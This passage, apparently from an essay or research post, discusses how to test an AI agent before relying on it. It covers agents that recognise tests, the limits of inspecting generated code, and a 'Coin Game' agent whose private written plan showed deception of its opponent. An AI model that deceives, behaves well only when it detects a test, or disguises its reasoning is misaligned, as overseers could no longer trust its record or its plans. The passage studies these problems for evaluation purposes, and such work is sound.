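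The last choice is how to test the agent before relying on it. A record of good behaviour is weak evidence if the agent can recognise tests, and it can mislead even if the agent can't, as in the random trial of the careful car. A better trial would let other drivers learn the car's policy before measuring how well it works. Inspecting code avoids some of these problems, and a program is far easier to inspect than the neural network that wrote it. But inspection covers only that program, and the model can write a different one for the next match. In the Coin Game, the clearest evidence of deception was the agent's written plan, which its opponent never saw. The agent had no reason to disguise the plan, and might have written it differently if it had expected the opponent to read it.
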